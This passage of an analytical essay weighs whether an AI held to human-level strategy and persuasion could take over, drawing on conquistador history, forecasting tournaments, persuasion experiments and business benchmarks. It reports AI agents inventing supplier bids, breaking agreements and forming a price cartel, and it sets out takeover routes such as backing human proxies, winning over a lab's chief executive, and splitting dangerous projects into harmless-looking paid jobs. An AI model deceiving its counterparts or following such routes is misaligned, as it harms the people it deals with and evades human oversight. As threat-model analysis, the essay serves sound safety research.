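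The most serious dispute concerns disease. According to Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, smallpox helped Cortés take the capital in 1521 as much as military resources and strategy did. Readers of Kokotajlo's post made a similar objection. He replied that smallpox arrived only after Cortés had fled the city, that it also struck his allies, and that he still had to fight his way in against a huge army. Kokotajlo had relied on Wikipedia for the post. Before reading a 1,400-page history of the conquests, he listed his questions about them in *Predictions/questions about conquistadors*, starting with disease. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he reported that his overall opinion had not changed.

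His reply accounts for the fall of the capital better than for what followed. The Spaniards later broke their treaties and subdued the allies who had won the war for them, and a commenter on the post suggests that disease may have helped them do it. Takeover requires lasting control, so this later stage matters as much as the victory. Kokotajlo's best evidence against the disease explanation is Afonso, who succeeded without an epidemic, but Afonso took ports and did not try to conquer the empires behind them. In both cases where a small force brought down an empire, the victims were also suffering an epidemic. Three cases are too few to separate the effect of disease from the effects of weapons and local divisions.

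Kokotajlo thinks the missing factor is cunning. In his view, the conquerors were good at judging when they could break their word and whom they could win over, while local rulers often misjudged them. Pizarro got close to the Inca emperor by promising to come in peace, then seized him. Kokotajlo attributes this cunning to experience rather than exceptional talent, because he finds it implausible that one small region produced so much talent at once. Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent a century capturing ports along the African coast, while local rulers had never faced such an enemy.

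Nothing in the historical record suggests that the conquerors were more cunning than the best of their opponents. Cortés had to fight his way out of Tenochtitlán with heavy losses, and Pizarro's men fought a civil war among themselves. The Inca emperor whom Pizarro captured had just defeated his own brother in a war for the throne. Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet, escaped and destroyed four columns of their reinforcements, though he failed to retake the capital. The Tlaxcalans, who allied with Cortés, had their own reasons to want the Aztecs gone. These were capable people who lacked information about the newcomers. If the fourth premise is a claim about skill, the conquests count against it as a general rule about taking control.

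A weaker version of the premise may still hold, which is that an attacker must be better at strategy than its actual opponents are at the time. The conquerors met that standard if Kokotajlo is right about their experience. An AI under the human-level ceiling might meet it too, since matching the best human experts would make it a better strategist than many governments. It would lose that advantage against defenders with equally capable AI advisers.

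The comparison with AI is weakest on surprise and experience. One reader of Kokotajlo's post asked why small forces do not take over weak countries today, and suggested among other reasons that a leading power might punish the attempt. The Aztecs had no such protector and no warning, whereas today's governments have allies and a large literature on AI takeover. Kokotajlo also concedes that no AI would have experience of taking over the world, but suggests that greater intelligence might provide the same benefits as experience. The human-level ceiling rules this out, because such intelligence would amount to superhuman strategy. The AI would need some other advantage over defenders who had time to prepare. Kokotajlo suggests several that do not depend on new physical technology, including better software for piloting military drones, missile defence and cyberwarfare.

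## Whether long-range planning rewards superhuman skill

An AI would gain from planning better than the best human groups only if better planning brought better results. In chess it does, since a stronger program still beats a weaker one even when both are far better than the world champion. Running a country may be different. Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that extra skill matters less the further a plan reaches into the future. If they are right, a superhuman AI strategist would be less dangerous than it sounds. But a hostile AI would then also lose little by being limited to human-level strategy, so that limit would protect people less than the necessity argument implies.

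### The AI chief executive and the AI adviser

Barak and Edelman divide goals into short-term and long-term. A short-term goal leads to a product that people can judge on its own merits, such as software that meets its specification or a choice of stocks for next week. A long-term goal, such as raising a company's value over a decade, needs a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until someone has carried it out. A bridge has to stand for many years, but engineers can test the design before they build, so bridge design counts as short-term. This distinction is close to the one between verifiable and unverifiable domains, and just as blurred. One reader replied that mathematicians pursue long programmes too. Richard Hamilton's outline for proving the Poincaré conjecture showed its worth only when Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. The same reader thought that many politicians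 look no further than the next election.

Barak and Edelman grant, for the sake of argument, the existence of a powerful AI with long-term goals. They argue that loss of control also requires AIs with long-term goals to be the only powerful ones in several key domains, so that a country or company using only short-term AI would fall badly behind. They add this condition because a hostile AI would face future people who have short-term AI. They doubt that the condition will hold.

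Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other staffed entirely by AI. In the first, an AI adviser proposes a decision and explains it in terms people can check, such as that selling a product at a loss will win market share. In the second, the AI chief executive follows a plan that has no short explanation and pays off only if the firm sticks with it to the end, so the board would have to trust the AI blindly. Barak and Edelman compare such a plan to a queen sacrifice in chess that makes sense only in light of an enormous tree of possible replies. They see little to no evidence that such plans work outside games, and they doubt that a sensible board would accept one.

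Their reason concerns prediction. A simple rule of thumb, such as assuming average weather for the season, has roughly the same error at any horizon. A skilled forecaster's error starts well below that and rises towards it as the horizon lengthens. The value of skill is the difference between the two errors, which disappears at some horizon. They cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to work only on questions that are too hard for simple rules but not impossible to answer.

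This is convincing about single predictions over long periods, but a planner can revise the plan along the way. A navigator who cannot forecast the weather a month ahead can still correct course every morning, and a better navigator makes better corrections. Skill that helps over a week would then help in every week of a ten-year plan. Barak and Edelman could answer that such corrections are short-term work, which defenders' AI could do as well. That may be right, but the dispute would then be about who has the better short-term systems rather than about planning.

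A contest also rewards skill differently from a forecast. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, calls the room to improve beyond human performance "headroom". She agrees that chaotic systems may offer little of it, but she lists competitive tasks among those likely to offer a lot, because a small lead over an opponent is valuable however good both already are. She guesses that headroom is large in the domains that matter, though she doesn't consider this obvious. She also describes a world in which it is small, where much better advertisements soon meet much better resistance to advertising. Another reader of Barak and Edelman's essay objected more simply that an AI needs only one elaborate strategy that works, whereas Barak and Edelman would have to show that none does.

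### Swedish executives and doctors

Barak and Edelman support their claim with figures from Dal Bó and colleagues on cognitive test scores from Swedish men's army entrance examinations. They wanted to see whether the people who make the longest-range decisions have the highest scores.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (Swedish kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
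| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640,000 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679,000 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675,000 |

They argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leading a company, chief executives would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above the mean. The heads of large firms averaged 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, lower than the doctors.

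The figures show that a man could reach the top of a large Swedish firm without an exceptional score. They are much weaker evidence of how much a higher score would have helped him, because boards choose on many traits at once. Suppose that overall suitability has a correlation r with test scores, and that both follow a bell curve. People who are z standard deviations above the mean in suitability will then average r × z standard deviations above the mean in test scores. If the heads of large firms were 3 standard deviations above the mean in suitability, their average score of 0.85 would imply that r is about 0.28. Cognitive skill could then matter a good deal as one trait among several. Medical schools choose their students largely by examination results, which explains the doctors' average.

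Two patterns in the table count somewhat against Barak and Edelman. Scores rise with firm size, as one would expect if skill mattered more where more was at stake, although large firms may simply attract stronger candidates. The heads of large firms also earned about three times as much as doctors, so firms were paying a great deal for some ability that the army's test did not capture. An AI that matched the best human executives would have that ability too.

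The data also cover only human levels of skill, so they cannot show what far greater skill would achieve. Barak and Edelman consider whether firms would do better with cleverer chief executives than they now hire, but find this implausible given how much firms already pay them. Their other evidence is that chief executives' success transfers poorly between firms. Steve Jobs, for example, did far better at Apple than at NeXT. This suggests that circumstances matter a great deal, and no amount of skill could remove their effect.

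### Dead ends in training

Barak and Edelman also doubt that training could produce a superhuman long-range planner. In reinforcement learning, a system that gets its reward only at the end of a task learns nothing useful from an attempt that went irretrievably wrong on the way. If each step has a probability p of leading to a dead end, an attempt of H steps survives with probability

S = (1 − p)^H

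With a 1% chance of a dead end at each step, a 100-step attempt reaches the end 37% of the time, and a 1,000-step attempt about 0.004% of the time. The trainer would need about 23,000 attempts at the longer task to complete it once. If the chance of a dead end falls tenfold, to 0.1%, the 1,000-step attempt reaches the end 37% of the time, as often as the 100-step attempt did at 1%.

Checking the work along the way helps even more. Suppose a trainer can test progress every 100 steps and restart from the last good position when an attempt fails. Completing the 1,000 steps then takes about 1,700 steps of practice on average, compared with about 2.3 million without the saved positions, even if each failed attempt stops at once. Barak and Edelman give this as one reason for the success of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing itself, since a player can go back to an earlier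 position in a game and try something else. People can't return to an earlier point in a merger or a war and try again.

They doubted that an AI could make up the difference by learning on the job. They estimated that a worker reads about 2 million tokens (fragments of words) a year, whereas a future AI might train on a trillion. They equated that to 5 million years of work, though their own figures give 500,000, which is still a very large gap.

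When they wrote, with GPT-3 as their example of a text generator, they could say that reinforcement learning had had very limited success outside games and other simple settings. Between 2023 and February 2026, METR's estimates of the 50% time horizon grew about 180-fold. If fatal errors occur at a constant rate, that rate fell about 180-fold per minute of work. Most of this progress came in software, where an agent can return to a saved version of its code after a failed test, so it fits the calculation with saved positions. It doesn't show that developers have found a way to train on goals that take years to judge. It also doesn't show whether the skill came from practice on whole long tasks or carried over from shorter ones.

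### Forecasting tournaments

Planning depends on prediction, and predictions are easier to score than plans. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a claim similar to Barak and Edelman's, predicting that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, because people already forecast them nearly as well as chance allows.

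On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament on a public forecasting site, for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AIs also took second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants. The questions included oil prices and limits on building data centres. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning program, says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the competing startups, compares recent tournaments to exhibition matches, though the forecaster now thinks AI is close to human performance.

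Results are more mixed when AI systems are tested against the best people. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in past tournaments. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One system ranked slightly above the superforecasters' median on prediction-market questions, which often require judgement about one-off events.

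The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to extrapolate to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this and adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although teams do better. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute also lists the old baseline among its caveats. Good Judgment also points out that an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. Metaculus compared bots with its own professional forecasters in four quarterly contests, the last covering the second quarter of 2025. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of those and later analyses, reports that the professionals led in all four, though their margin in one could have been due to chance. The professionals still led individual bots in May 2026.

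Together, the results suggest that AI reached roughly the level of good human forecasters during 2026. Whether it will go well beyond that level bears more directly on Narayanan and Kapoor's claim. In support of their claim, *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) analysed 527 forecasters on ForecastBench as of 11 August and found that none reliably beat the market price it had been given, after allowing for the number of tests. This included the superforecasters' median and the AI system that came closest. A market price already pools many people's judgement, so it is hard to beat and may be the limit. Against this, one AI developer turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, according to Hindustan Times. That was the sixth-best return in the site's history, but the best results among so many accounts will include some very lucky ones.

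All of these tests cover short periods. The Metaculus Cup runs for four months, and a forecaster at the startup Mantic told Hindustan Times that human judgement still has an edge when forecasting years ahead, though nobody has been able to test this rigorously. There is some evidence that skill helps over most of a year. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell what would happen from what wouldn't as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. The superforecasters' horizon was therefore five times as long, which fits Barak and Edelman's picture of a limit but puts that limit further away for skilled forecasters.

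A planner also needs to forecast how its own actions would change the odds, such as how leaking a document or paying a newspaper would affect the chance that a government falls. The tournaments barely test this. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes conditional forecasts as the first step towards these causal forecasts, and reports that AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts at the institute thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions. They plan to study causal forecasts in a clone of the strategy game Civilization, because an experimenter can load a saved game, change one thing and watch what follows.

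Developers can already replay real events to a limited degree. They give a bot only the information available before some past date, score its forecast, adjust the bot and run it again. This gives fast feedback on slow events, provided the bot hasn't already been exposed to the outcome. But the record contains only what people did, so it cannot show what an alternative plan would have achieved. Forecasting also works badly where the past is a poor guide. Astral Codex Ten notes that forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. It adds that they had given a 5% chance of AI solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, during 2026. A takeover attempt would have no precedent, which would handicap both attackers and defenders.

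### Vending machines, a shop and a café

Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents in business, has produced the most direct evidence on long-range management. In its simulation, an AI runs a vending machine business for a year, ordering stock, setting prices and dealing with unreliable suppliers, and is scored on the money it has at the end. On the September 2026 leaderboard of Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first with an average of $15,515 over five runs, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000, about four times the best model's average.

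The human figure is an estimate, not the result of people playing the game. Still, the gap is large, and the setting suits AI because it has a clear final score and allows restarts. The gap also shows that skill can matter over a simulated year, at least up to a good human level. A ruthless trader would recognise some of the models' methods. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes Claude Opus 5 inventing supplier bids and breaking agreements with rival agents. Futurism reports that, in a version with competing machines, a Claude model organised a price cartel and steered its rivals to expensive suppliers.

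Real businesses have gone worse. In April 2026 Andon Labs gave Luna, an agent built on Claude, a shop in San Francisco and $100,000. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that just over $60,000 was left after about five months. The shop had taken in around $20,000, and the AI had cost about as much to run. Luna priced a book that normally sells for $25 at $48. It also wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts before Luna recommended dismissal, which it did only after the lab prompted it to look for its own policies.

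A Stockholm café run by Mona, another of the company's agents, had still not made a profit by 12 November 2026. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026) reports that Mona noticed pastries going to waste in the summer and stopped ordering fresh food altogether, so lunchtime customers found an empty display and left. In a newer test, AIs think up their own businesses and run them on the open market. In early December 2026, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* showed that these businesses had each made between zero and four sales, with small losses. A service for printing funeral programmes had lost the most, $503 on two sales.

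None of these trials has a human comparison, and many new shops lose money in their first months under human owners. Luna's shop also pays $7,500 a month in rent, which would come to $37,500 over five months, though it's unclear from the reports whether the rent came out of its budget. Still, an experienced shopkeeper would not have forgotten the attendance policy or emptied the food counter. These failures of memory and common sense place current AI well below human level in business. They cannot show whether skill above human level would improve results, since no system has come close to that level.

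### What small returns would mean for an attacker

If Barak and Edelman are right, skill beyond that of the best human experts adds almost nothing over long horizons. An AI held to expert level by the human-level ceiling could then achieve nearly as much as a more skilled planner with the same resources. In that case, the fourth premise of the necessity argument, that the AI must be better at strategy than the best human groups, looks false.

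If f keeps rising steeply above e, the ceiling does deprive an AI of a valuable advantage, but an AI without the ceiling would then be the formidable strategist that Barak and Edelman don't expect. So small returns to skill and the ceiling can't both be reassuring, unless returns are moderate and each is only partly reassuring. The forecasting evidence leans towards small returns, since neither people nor AI reliably beat the market. The argument from contests leans towards larger returns, and no experiment has yet compared the two in a real struggle between skilled opponents.

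If strategic skill brings only small returns, something else would decide the contest, and the attacker would not necessarily win. Resources might decide it, and people start with nearly all of them. Grace argues that most human power comes from access to a society's accumulated knowledge and organisation rather than from individual intelligence. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann's help. She also notes that if AI systems work for owners who keep the earnings, the systems gain nothing from being productive. An AI would have to steal its resources or persuade someone to hand them over.

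An AI could also gain an advantage through skill in verifiable domains, where the ceiling doesn't apply. Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking and parts of science within a few decades. If a hostile AI had a large lead in those fields, being equally good at strategy would do little to protect people.

### AI-aided defenders

Barak and Edelman answer that people will have those skills too, through AI systems of their own. They suggest that AI could help people write software with mathematical proofs of its security, which would protect sensitive systems from any human or AI hacker. AI systems with short-term goals could monitor those with long-term goals. Defenders might also extract useful components from a powerful system without copying its long-term goals. Because checking a solution is usually easier than finding it, a complex system could explain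 its plan to a simpler one, much as undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics that took generations of physicists to discover.

Some of this help already exists for strategy as well as for software. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, an assistant running on GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, made people's forecasts 24 to 28% more accurate in an experiment with 991 participants. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* lists hedge funds among the quickest buyers and says that Mantic has worked for the British government. Expert-level advice on prediction is therefore no longer scarce, though this doesn't amount to a defence against a hostile AI.

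A person with an AI tool may still be at a disadvantage against an AI agent that acts for itself. Grace gives three possible reasons. Developers might be unable to build an equivalent tool without producing an agent. An agent can fit every step to the final goal, whereas a tool handles only its own part of the job. Using a tool also takes time, as reaching for a calculator does. She thinks this delay matters little in a single large decision but a lot in fast-moving strategic situations. In a cyberattack that unfolds in minutes, for example, defenders who wait for human approval at every step would lose time to the attacker.

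The defence also depends on the defenders' systems being on their side. Barak and Edelman hold that systems with only short-term goals cannot, by design, have the goal of taking over the world, though they concede that training in short episodes might accidentally produce long-term goals. Companies may also use systems with long-term goals. Andon Labs built Luna and Mona to run businesses indefinitely. Both were bad managers, but a company that found a profitable version would want to keep it running.

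### Strategy stealing

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, gives the most developed form of the idea that defenders can match an attacker. The name comes from game theory, where a player can sometimes rule out an opponent's advantage by showing that he could use the opponent's winning plan himself. Christiano supposes that an AI with its own aims controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. He credits Jessica Taylor with an argument that people should then end up with about 99% of the influence over the future. They could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If each group gained influence as effectively as the AI does, all 100 players would be in the same position, and each could expect an equal share.

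The argument requires only that people use their resources as effectively as the AI does, not that they be cleverer. A lasting difference in effectiveness would undo the result, and a larger difference would undo it sooner. Suppose the AI starts with 1% of all resources. If its resources grew by 10% a year and everyone else's by 5%, it would need about 99 years to catch up. If its resources doubled every year while everyone else's stayed the same, it would need less than seven.

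Several things could create such a difference. The groups need AI help that is as capable as the attacker and works faithfully for them. If the strongest systems share the attacker's aims, the defenders may not really control their 99%, because the systems managing it would not use it in their interest. Even faithful help could fall behind, because an assistant that defers to its users' wishes at each step will pass up some moves, such as breaking the law, that an attacker would make to gain long-run influence.

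Copying a strategy also requires seeing and understanding it. The assumption looks weakest for an AI far beyond human ability, which might use plans that no person could follow. The human-level ceiling removes much of this problem for long-range planning, because the best human experts could have devised the AI's strategies and could therefore recognise them. Secrecy would still be a problem. Defenders cannot copy a plan that they discover only when it succeeds, and an AI that spent a year preparing in secret would have used its resources against opponents who were not yet competing.

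The symmetry breaks most clearly when the two sides have different weaknesses. Taylor's argument concerns a contest over a fixed total, in which one side's loss is the other's gain. But a war can destroy much of what both sides are fighting over, and people cannot accept their own deaths in exchange for a larger share of the future. An engineered disease would kill people but not damage software, and the defenders have no equivalent weapon. Stealing the attacker's strategy would not help them, so they would have to stop the attack itself with vaccines, filters and guarded laboratories.

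## How much persuasion a takeover needs

An AI trying to take over without a robot workforce has to get some humans to work for it and others to leave it alone, while the defenders have to keep those same humans on their side. If winning these people over takes more skill than the best human persuaders have, an AI limited to human-level persuasion can't take over by any route that depends on people.

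### Four levels of persuasion

A person with ordinary competence can explain a job, agree a price and write a polite email. Experts, such as champion debaters, veteran fundraisers and confidence tricksters, win people over much more often. A system slightly above the best humans would beat those experts by a measurable margin under the same conditions, though many people would still refuse it. The highest level is the ability to convince almost anyone of almost anything. The ceiling limits an AI to the first two levels.

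In *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an organiser of tabletop exercises about AI scenarios expects powerful AI systems to get most people to do something "slightly crazy", such as turning against a trusted adviser because of false evidence. The author does not expect them to convince anyone that 1 + 1 = 3, and doubts that an AI would need to.

The level of persuasion needed also depends on how freely the AI can choose its targets. If it needs any ten helpers and can approach 10,000 people, a success rate of one in a thousand is enough. But if it needs the one engineer who holds a particular password, it has to persuade that engineer. Even under the ceiling, it could adapt to each person as well as the human best suited to persuading them, which no single human can do.

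| Purpose | What has to happen | Lowest level that seems enough | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring help | Someone does a described task for pay | Ordinary competence | The helper guesses the purpose, talks or quits |
| Deceiving a target | Someone believes one false thing for long enough to act on it | Ordinary competence if any victim will do, expert level for one particular person | A colleague checks |
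| Winning a political leader | A powerful person follows the AI's advice against that of others | Expert level | Rivals, staff and other AI systems |
| Holding a mass following | Many people support a cause for years at some cost to themselves | Expert level, with an organisation and favourable circumstances | Counter-campaigns and fading enthusiasm |

The third column is a judgement based on what people have already done. Swindlers, spymasters and demagogues have achieved all four purposes, so none of the four strictly requires superhuman skill. But most people who try to win over a head of state fail, and an attacker may get only one chance. Superhuman persuasion would make success more reliable, and lacking it would matter most when the AI has a single target and little time.

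### Debaters, canvassers and a £1 bonus

AI already persuades people better than human experts do in short typed conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) describes four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations between October 2025 and May 2026. A program matched each participant at random with a human persuader, an AI persuader or, as a control, an AI that discussed a neutral topic. Participants did not know whether their partner was human. In the first three experiments, the persuader argued for one of ten positions on British policy, usually for about 14 minutes, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after.

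The human side was strong. It included 56 elite debaters, some of them world championship competitors, who researched their issues in advance, practised on real participants and competed for £1,000 bonuses. For the second experiment, debaters got a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at key moments. The professional canvassers in the third had held a median of about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

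The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 competed against canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity.

| Human persuaders | Outcome | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 56 elite debaters | Agreement, 0 to 100 | 6.0 points |
| 43 elite debaters after coaching | Agreement, 0 to 100 | 4.1 points |
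| 19 professional canvassers | Agreement, 0 to 100 | 5.9 points |
| 18 charity canvassers | Pence given out of £1 | 14.7 pence |

The AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence relative to the control group, about three times the canvassers' increase of 6.6 pence.

The AI's lead seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it fell 4.2 points behind the unrestricted version, almost exactly level with the coached debaters. It also made fewer checkable factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasive effect very well, better than the number of accurate claims did.

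This result does not refute the human-level ceiling, because the ceiling does not apply to short conversations with a countable outcome and does not limit speed. At human speed, the AI was no better than the coached debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than these debaters.

Progress has been fast. In *This House Debates AI*, an earlier comparison, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B won 51.2% of 100 Oxford-style debates against 20 experienced debaters. Raters decided who won, so the result does not measure changes of opinion.

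In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform people working with AI at persuasion or forecasting. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply, treats both predictions as already false or soon to be. The newer experiments also count against the persuasion prediction, though they don't settle it. The debaters had AI coaching beforehand, but the experimenters disabled copying and pasting, so nobody could use AI-written text during a conversation.

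### From a donation to lasting cooperation

An AI planning a takeover would need more from people than a changed rating or a few pence, because some of its helpers would have to keep secrets or break rules for months or years.

The effects in the experiments faded. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The AI still led by 1.5 points. Participants in the charity experiment received a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. One conversation therefore has a small lasting effect at most. An AI could talk to the same person every day, but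 it is unknown whether repetition would sustain or compound the effect.

How much an AI changes people's opinions is also a poor guide to how much it changes their actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which AI systems asked 14,779 British adults to support real campaigns. In the second, a conversation raised the share who signed a petition with their name and email address by 19.7 percentage points. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 conditions in one experiment and 0.18 across 8 strategies in the other, though with so few conditions a moderate relationship could have gone unnoticed. Loading a conversation with facts was the best of the eight strategies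 for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures.

In the petition experiments, conversations changed opinions mainly among people who had disagreed with the campaign, but changed behaviour mainly among people who already supported it. This suggests that an AI would find it easier to get sympathisers to act than to turn opponents into helpers. Few people sympathise with an AI takeover, so the AI would have to disguise its aims.

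Signing a petition takes a minute, and giving away part of an unexpected pound costs almost nothing. Neither act risks prison, dismissal or the anger of friends. Nobody argued the other side in these experiments, and participants had chosen to join a paid study. A person deciding whether to commit a crime for an AI could take time to think, ask a friend or call the police.

Lies would also come to light over time. Hackenburg and colleagues found that participants could hardly tell whether their partner was making things up, and that inaccurate claims persuaded them about as well as accurate ones. In a 14-minute conversation, a false claim does the persuader no harm. Over a year, the helper may check it, and one discovered lie could end the relationship and expose the plan. Nobody has tested whether an AI could avoid this. A human recruiter would also need far longer than 14 minutes to win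 that kind of commitment.

### Human proxies

The essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* points out that people with human abilities, such as Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte, have taken over states. Twentieth-century dictators could then order their subjects to build whatever weapons and infrastructure they wanted, as Stalin did with the atomic bomb. An AI that wanted this kind of power could help a human proxy rise, or more realistically several, and put more effort into those who made progress.

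The essay bases its argument about superintelligent AI on a historical premise about humans. If human persuasion was enough for Lenin, it is enough for an AI as persuasive as the best humans, and even the slight advantage in the title is unnecessary. But Lenin also needed luck, since he failed for years until a war gave him his chance. The author replies that an AI can wait too, that AI itself may cause a crisis through unemployment, and that deliberate pursuit of total power is far more common among dictators than among other people, which suggests that the pursuit works. This does suggest that trying helps, but if trying raised a person's odds a thousandfold, from one in a hundred million to one in a hundred thousand, nearly every attempt would still fail.

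Backing several proxies improves the odds up to a point. If each of n proxies independently has a probability q of taking power, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If each of 100 proxies independently has a 1% chance of winning, the chance that at least one wins is 63%. But proxies might also expose the plan. If each has a 1% chance of winning, a 2% chance of exposing the plan, and a 97% chance of doing neither, and a single exposure ruins the plan, then the chance that some proxy wins and nobody exposes it is 0.98^n − 0.97^n, where n is the number of proxies. This peaks at about 15% with 40 proxies and falls to about 8.5% with 100. These probabilities are invented, and real proxies would not be independent, since several might want the same office. The calculation still shows that using many proxies helps only if those who fail are unlikely to expose the plan.

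A human proxy who becomes dictator also has power of his own. If he can dismiss the AI, people have carried out a coup with its help, and the AI has not taken over. To take over, the AI would have to keep him dependent on it, or get him to build whatever it needs to operate without him. Lenin and Hitler did not face this problem, because they sought power for themselves.

The essay also describes a shorter route, in which an AI wins over the head of the company that makes it. The company's products write code that runs almost everywhere and talk to nearly a billion people, so the AI would gain a way to distribute spyware and find more helpers. It would have to persuade one person, who already deals with it every day and hopes it will turn out well. Engineers and security staff would still have to carry out the orders or fail to notice them.

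One commenter on the essay imagines an even smaller scenario, in which a few talented people become attached to a likeable AI that need not be very clever. They would work together because they all trusted it, and might take the initiative themselves. The commenter has the impression that young engineers and security experts, who would be the most useful recruits, seldom form such attachments. Another commenter doubts that people follow a leader because of arguments, since the cult leader Charles Manson controlled his followers with drugs and power games.

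### Resistance, rivals and the need for labour

A friend of the essay's author had argued that power is something like an efficient market. Software stays vulnerable until someone patches it, whereas people notice strange events and resist. This has some experimental support. Import AI (2025), a newsletter on AI research, describes a study in which participants who faced an AI persuader became harder to persuade as the experiment went on, perhaps because they had learned to recognise its style. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling a message as AI-generated doesn't make it less persuasive. The essay's author answers the friend that revolutions are common and that some dictators have kept power until they died. Resistance therefore makes a takeover less likely but not impossible, and it works best against methods that people can see.

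Rivals could also use the same tools. A commenter on the essay expects that if AI gave everyone similar powers of persuasion, more people would compete for influence and power would spread out. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) raises the possibility that AI-written messages for both sides of an argument might cancel out. This is most plausible for elections and public campaigns, where voters hear both sides, and less plausible for private conversations, because rivals don't know there is anything to answer. Equal access also depends on whoever supplies the systems. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that developers could decide which positions their models will argue for. A model with its own aims might also argue its opponents' case badly.

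Another commenter asks what an extremely persuasive AI would do if it could not run a civilisation without humans. The commenter also asks how the result would differ from a chief executive persuading people to live by his values. The AI would need its followers to keep the power stations running, so they could also shut them down. A reply suggests that the AI would convince everyone it was safe, speed up the deployment of robots and then take over. In that scenario, persuasion gives the AI time, but the takeover still depends on machines that can replace human labour.

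### Payment, impersonation and threats

An AI can get much of what it needs from people without persuading them that its requests are good. A commenter on the forum post *My brush with superhuman persuasion* concluded from the experiment discussed there that the most effective method is to bribe or blackmail someone and convince them that you will follow through.

Payment is the easiest substitute for persuasion, and hiring people takes only ordinary competence. Andon Labs' agent Luna already supervises paid human staff, though badly. An AI could divide a dangerous project into harmless-looking jobs, so that a courier, an electrician and a laboratory technician each did normal work without knowing what it was for. This works until a task looks suspicious or someone notices how the jobs fit together. A helper who understands the plan can report it or demand more money, and defenders can usually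 offer a larger reward.

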